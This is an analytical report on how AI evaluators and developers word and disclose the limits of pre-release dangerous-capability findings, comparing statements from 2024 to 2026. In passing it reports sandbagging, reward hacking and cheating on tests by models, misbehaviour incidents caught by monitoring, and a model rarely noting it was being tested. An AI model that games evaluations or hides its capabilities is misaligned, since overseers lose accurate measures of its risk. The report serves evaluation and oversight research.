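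The negative formula seems to suit an AI evaluator who has found no dangerous capability, because it makes no claim about what the model cannot do. Some evaluators already use similar wording. Apollo Research, in a summary on its *Scheming research* page, reports that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

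The formula works for auditors because readers have some idea of the work it is based on. Limited assurance has established procedures, and an auditor who skips them can face action from a regulator. AI evaluation has no agreed minimum of work, so the formula is only as informative as the accompanying description of the work done. A comparison with earlier models can also miss a risk that grows in small steps, as with Model M's updates.

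Reasonable assurance is a poor fit for the claim "Model M cannot help make a weapon", because the claim depends on what people will try in the future, while an auditor of emissions figures mostly checks things that have already happened. An AI evaluator can still give reasonable assurance on narrower questions about past events, such as whether the developer ran the test it described on checkpoint M-0503, scored it correctly and reported every run. An attestation could include both this assurance and a negative conclusion about the capability, as long as it kept them separate.

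### Low risk is a different claim

As the absence of a capability becomes harder to show, developers have started to rely more on claims about risk. A capability claim describes what a model can do, while a risk claim also depends on the model's inclinations, its safeguards, the people who might misuse it and the defences of their targets. For instance, Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, but the company released it broadly because of its safeguards.

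*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift in the company's policy from ruling capabilities in or out towards judging overall risk. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and that catastrophic risks remained low. The second conclusion involved judgment calls because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests.

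Anthropic made both a risk claim and a capability claim about Claude Opus 5. It assessed the risk from misalignment as "very low", reasoning that Opus 5 showed no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged very low risk. It also concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. A test in which Opus 5 did a researcher's job would refute the capability claim, but the risk claim might still hold if the company's monitoring were good enough. A monitoring failure could undermine the risk claim without changing what the model can do.

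An evaluator should never answer "the risk is low" when asked whether a capability is present. If it supports a risk claim, it should also state whether it believes the capability is present, believes it is absent, or does not know, and which safeguards the risk claim depends on. Readers who plan to use the weights without those safeguards need the evaluator's judgment about the capability itself.

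### Honest, overstated and empty wordings

A useful check on any draft is to ask what discovery would make it false. A single new jailbreak or a result in an untested language could disprove an overstated claim, while almost nothing, not even a disaster, would disprove an empty one. The examples below are invented.

| Subject | Honest | Overstated | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | "Model M failed all 50 independent attempts on our simulated network, at up to 50 million tokens each. For further attempts of this kind, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is 5.8 per cent." | "Model M cannot carry out cyberattacks." | "Model M did not raise significant concerns in cyber testing." |
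| Biology | "Model M scored 38 of 100 on a test we consider easier than real laboratory help, with refusals counted as correct. We had fixed 51 as our rule-out threshold. A third of the questions may not be relevant to weapons." | "Model M has no dangerous biological knowledge." | "No test is perfect, but our results were broadly reassuring." |
| Sandbagging | "We gave Model M a reason to fail and its score did not drop. It mentioned being tested in half of those samples. Fine-tuning on three worked examples raised its score by 2 points." | "Model M does not sandbag." | "We remained alert to the possibility of sandbagging." |
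| Overall risk | "We judge the risk from the public app low while its biology classifier works as tested. We have not ruled out the underlying capability." | "Model M is safe." | "Nothing came to our attention that would cause concern." |

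## How well did evaluators' statements from 2024 to 2026 disclose their limits?

Evaluators' statements about real models have rarely included every field in the invented attestations about Model M. The statements from November 2024 to November 2026 vary a great deal, and even two that METR published in the same month are very different.

Earlier in 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because people were unsure whether it was an auditor. METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described that work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or research collaborations. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. METR had reported on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023,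 so readers could have misunderstood its role for about a year.

### Two government reports from 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the two countries' AI safety institutes, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and identified it by a dated API name, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. The name is useful because the report gives the release date as 22 October in one place and 10 October in another.

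The institutes covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. On one biology test, reporting the model's results only with tools or only without them would have misled readers, so a conclusion should mention the configuration. The test was LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, the model scored significantly below human experts in all but one category tested. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

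The institutes also disclosed that they had spent much less on testing than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so the results might understate the model's ability. They expected users to find better techniques and more ways around the safeguards, because testing had taken place during "a limited period of access". They did not say how many days this was. They called their work a "partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time", and warned that an updated version might give different results.

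In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. The main difficulty this time was that they had tested an early version of the model, which lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their harness to help the model recover from errors, and made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1".

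Readers need that warning to interpret the scores. The UK institute gave each model ten attempts at each of its hacking challenges. On those it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79 per cent and the best comparison model solved 90 per cent. The gap could reflect weaker hacking ability or o1's trouble with tools. The US institute used a different set of 40 challenges and also allowed ten attempts, with up to 100 messages in each. There, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. Someone who saw only the UK figures, without the warning, could easily have underestimated the released model.

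The o1 report has a small gap in disclosing which information the institutes took from others. The institutes state that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, without specifying which. Presumably only OpenAI could have told them what it planned, but they do not attribute the statement to the company.

### METR's fullest statement

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to the invented attestations. It includes a dated log of METR's access. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was the final one, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. The report's results date from after that warning, except where METR clearly refers to an early checkpoint.

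METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. But readers can work out from the log and the report's publication date, 19 November, that METR collected its main results in a week at most. Without the log, they would have overestimated how long METR spent collecting those results.

The log also records that METR could see the model's reasoning only through a connection without "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copies of what a customer sends. OpenAI could therefore have kept copies of the test material METR used in those runs, a possible source of contamination.

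METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes about half the time. It also published what the estimate would have been under other scoring rules:

| Treatment | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Seven apparently faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
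| Reward hacking counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR judged that none of these would change its conclusion. Readers can check how much the choice of rule mattered, which they couldn't have done from the first figure alone.

The scope statement is also good. METR did not assess the model's alignment or the risks from misuse, weapons of mass destruction or persuasion. It also left out most kinds of sabotage inside an AI company, which it had covered in its GPT-5 evaluation. METR explained that deciding which kinds to include had been harder, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer.

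METR's conclusion covered the next six months. In the worst case, it projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered anything below 20 hours too short for the catastrophes it was studying. Because the projection gave a number and a date, it can be compared with later results. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 6 hours, or about 13 hours before correcting for reward hacking, and both are within the projection. The 20-hour limit is harder to check because METR based it partly on confidential information from OpenAI.

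The forecast would fail if progress suddenly sped up, and METR wrote that it "cannot rule out significant trend-breaks". METR hoped to find a way to catch such breaks early, but did not promise to tell readers if one occurred. The stated condition is useful, but readers would have to notice for themselves if it stopped holding.

METR summarised the assurances from OpenAI that it relied on and disclosed that it had not verified them. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only to protect confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. OpenAI still had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust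 formal oversight". In 2024 METR had needed a separate post to explain this. This time the warning came with the evaluation, but only in a footnote.

### Two short summaries in June 2026

METR's next statements were much shorter, perhaps because it was putting more effort into company-wide assessments such as its Frontier Risk Report. On 9 June, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR wrote, "We were not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5".

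METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the tests, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

The conclusion is honest, but METR said very little about the work behind it. It did not state its token budget, the number of attempts at each task, or whether Anthropic could change the text. It also did not say how many days it had, although that would help readers judge its request for more time. It identified the older model it used for comparison as "an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview", but did not identify the checkpoint it tested.

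On 26 June, METR published a summary on GPT-5.6 Sol that was better in several respects. METR had API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version. It also had the model's raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's harness and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR repeated its warning that OpenAI had a legal right to block some conclusions. But it did not explain "railfree", which presumably means without safeguards, or say which version produced its scores. It also gave no number of days or token budget.

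METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, although the model's cheating had left METR without a robust measurement. METR disclosed this and said it had relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Unlike in November, however, it did not summarise OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire or say whether it had checked them.

OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, and METR said it was "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment" that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. Transformer objected that METR had devoted much of a brief summary to this reassurance, and that Apollo Research's results might complicate it, since the model mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested.

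The evidence for this claim seems weak. The incidents OpenAI caught show that its monitoring can work, but not how many incidents it missed. METR's June summary contained no lapse condition for reconsidering the reassurance after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened the next month.

### Texts that Anthropic could edit

METR's September summaries on Anthropic's models opened with a note on independence, which its June summary on Mythos 5 had lacked. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card.

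This power is broader than the one OpenAI was supposed to use in 2025, when both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. Requiring METR's approval of the final text should keep out statements METR disagrees with. It gives less protection against the removal of true but unwelcome statements, because METR could still approve what remained. Readers would need the first draft, or a list of the changes, to know whether anything had been removed this way.

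METR also reported that it had API access for 10 business days for both its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 and the one on Claude Opus 5.5 published three weeks later (METR, 2026). That was longer than evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but only half the minimum that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes for its lowest access level.

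The summary on Opus 5.5 has an especially clear scope statement. METR set out to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment, and its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies.

On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as observations from 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR directed readers to its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, which had come out four days before the summary and drew on much more internal information. It also explained that the assessment calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", so readers can match the two documents and rely on the assessment.

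Of these statements, this one comes closest to a lapse notice. It would be even more useful if it compared "Model 3 Early" with the released model, since the label suggests that development continued after METR's tests.

### A tester but no result

Sometimes readers learn that an outsider tested a model but not what the outsider found. For example, the US institute published its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the 2024 report on the model states that "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time."

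The UK institute may have had good reasons to withhold its findings, since private tests of dangerous biology could contain hazardous details, whereas its American counterpart had used a public benchmark. But the UK institute could still have published the number of questions, the days spent and a one-sentence conclusion. Without these, readers can't tell whether it found the model harmless, found it alarming or couldn't reach a conclusion. They could at least see that findings existed and that the institute chose not to publish them.

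Developers' statements can have the same problem in a less obvious form. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), external evaluators "including Frontier Design and METR" tested the model before release. That would be equally true if both evaluators had serious concerns about what they found, so on its own it gives readers no reason to change their estimate of the model's danger. The word "including" also leaves open how many other evaluators there were.

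Anthropic reports in the next sentence of the post that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on the company's own alignment audit. A hurried reader could easily assume that the outside tests supported this result, although METR had not assessed alignment. METR published its own summary the same day, so readers could look up the limits of its work, but when an evaluator publishes nothing, readers have only the developer's statement.

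### The statements compared

In this table, "stated" means readers could use the information as it stands, and "partly" means something important is missing or unclear. A dash means the field has no grade, which differs from "not stated". Each of the last two rows has grades for a single sentence by Anthropic about outside testing, and the sentence in the final row comes from the company's system card.

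| Model and date | Version | Access | Days | Budget | Scope | Reliance | Review rights | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Nov 2024 | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| o1, Dec 2024 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly |
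| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not stated | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Partly | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Sept 2026 | – | Stated | Stated | – | – | Stated | Stated | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sept 2026 | – | Stated | Stated | – | Stated | – | Stated | – |
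| Claude Mythos 5.2, Nov 2026 | Partly | Stated | – | – | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly |
| Opus 5.5, launch-post sentence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Opus 5.5, system-card sentence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The institutes' reports are rated "partly" for review rights because they disclose that the developers received initial findings before release, but don't disclose enough about who controlled the text.

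Disclosure of review rights has improved most. Since November 2025, METR has described the developer's power over the text in every statement in the table except the one on Mythos 5. Disclosure of access has also improved, and the number of days reappeared in September after being absent in June.

Disclosure of the budget, by contrast, has got worse. The institutes gave limits on attempts and messages in 2024 and METR gave a token limit in 2025, but neither of METR's June 2026 summaries gives a limit. Readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol summary could look up METR's usual procedure for its software tasks, but they would have to assume that METR followed it. This omission matters more now because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens.

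None of the statements has a full lapse clause. The evaluators warn that other versions may behave differently, or that a forecast depends on a trend, but they don't commit to announcing when a conclusion has stopped holding. In several cases, the exact model version is also still hard to find. Secrecy doesn't easily explain these omissions. METR could have added the missing days and token limit to its Mythos 5 summary in one sentence, and neither fact would have helped an attacker.

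The sample is small and hand-picked, so its pattern may not hold more widely. METR wrote six of the eight statements by evaluators, and every model came from Anthropic or OpenAI. METR is also unlikely to be typical, because its staff contributed to both STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). An average evaluator may well disclose less.

The table also leaves out METR's reports on o3 and GPT-5. METR's list of model evaluation reports has 15 entries, 12 marked as partnerships with developers and 3, all on Chinese models, marked "No company involvement". The list omits all three Mythos summaries and the evaluations of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in METR (2025). Some of the table's grades are debatable. For example, someone could reasonably give GPT-5.6 Sol "stated" for its version, since METR did name the final checkpoint.

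### The evaluator's account and the developer's

Anthropic described the outside tests of Opus 5.5 much more briefly than METR did. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), the company concluded that the model was far from able to replace its researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

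That may be accurate, but "consistent with" is a weak claim. A short test with little chance of detecting a doubling would also produce findings consistent with no doubling. The sentence also omits METR's warning that METR was not checking compliance with any threshold. The warning appears in METR's own text in the full system card, but people who read only the executive summary may think outsiders confirmed Anthropic's determination.

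Sometimes the developer has disclosed more than the evaluator. METR's GPT-5 report left out the exact model, but Sato pointed out that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this. METR also redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. According to Sato, none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, but readers had to look in the online comments to find the list of redactions.

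OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives the model checkpoints and dates of SecureBio's tests and the token limits of the UK institute's tests. On those details, the developer's account is more informative than METR's own summary on Mythos 5.

These few cases don't show that evaluators generally disclose more than developers. Developers seem able to report facts about a test just as well when they choose to. But a developer has less reason to repeat the limits an evaluator places on a favourable conclusion, and the Opus 5.5 summary left those limits out. An evaluator could guard against this by agreeing with the developer in advance on one sentence that the developer must use whenever it mentions the test. For Opus 5.5, that sentence might have been: "METR tested the model's AI research abilities for 10 business days and did not assess its alignment or its compliance with our thresholds."
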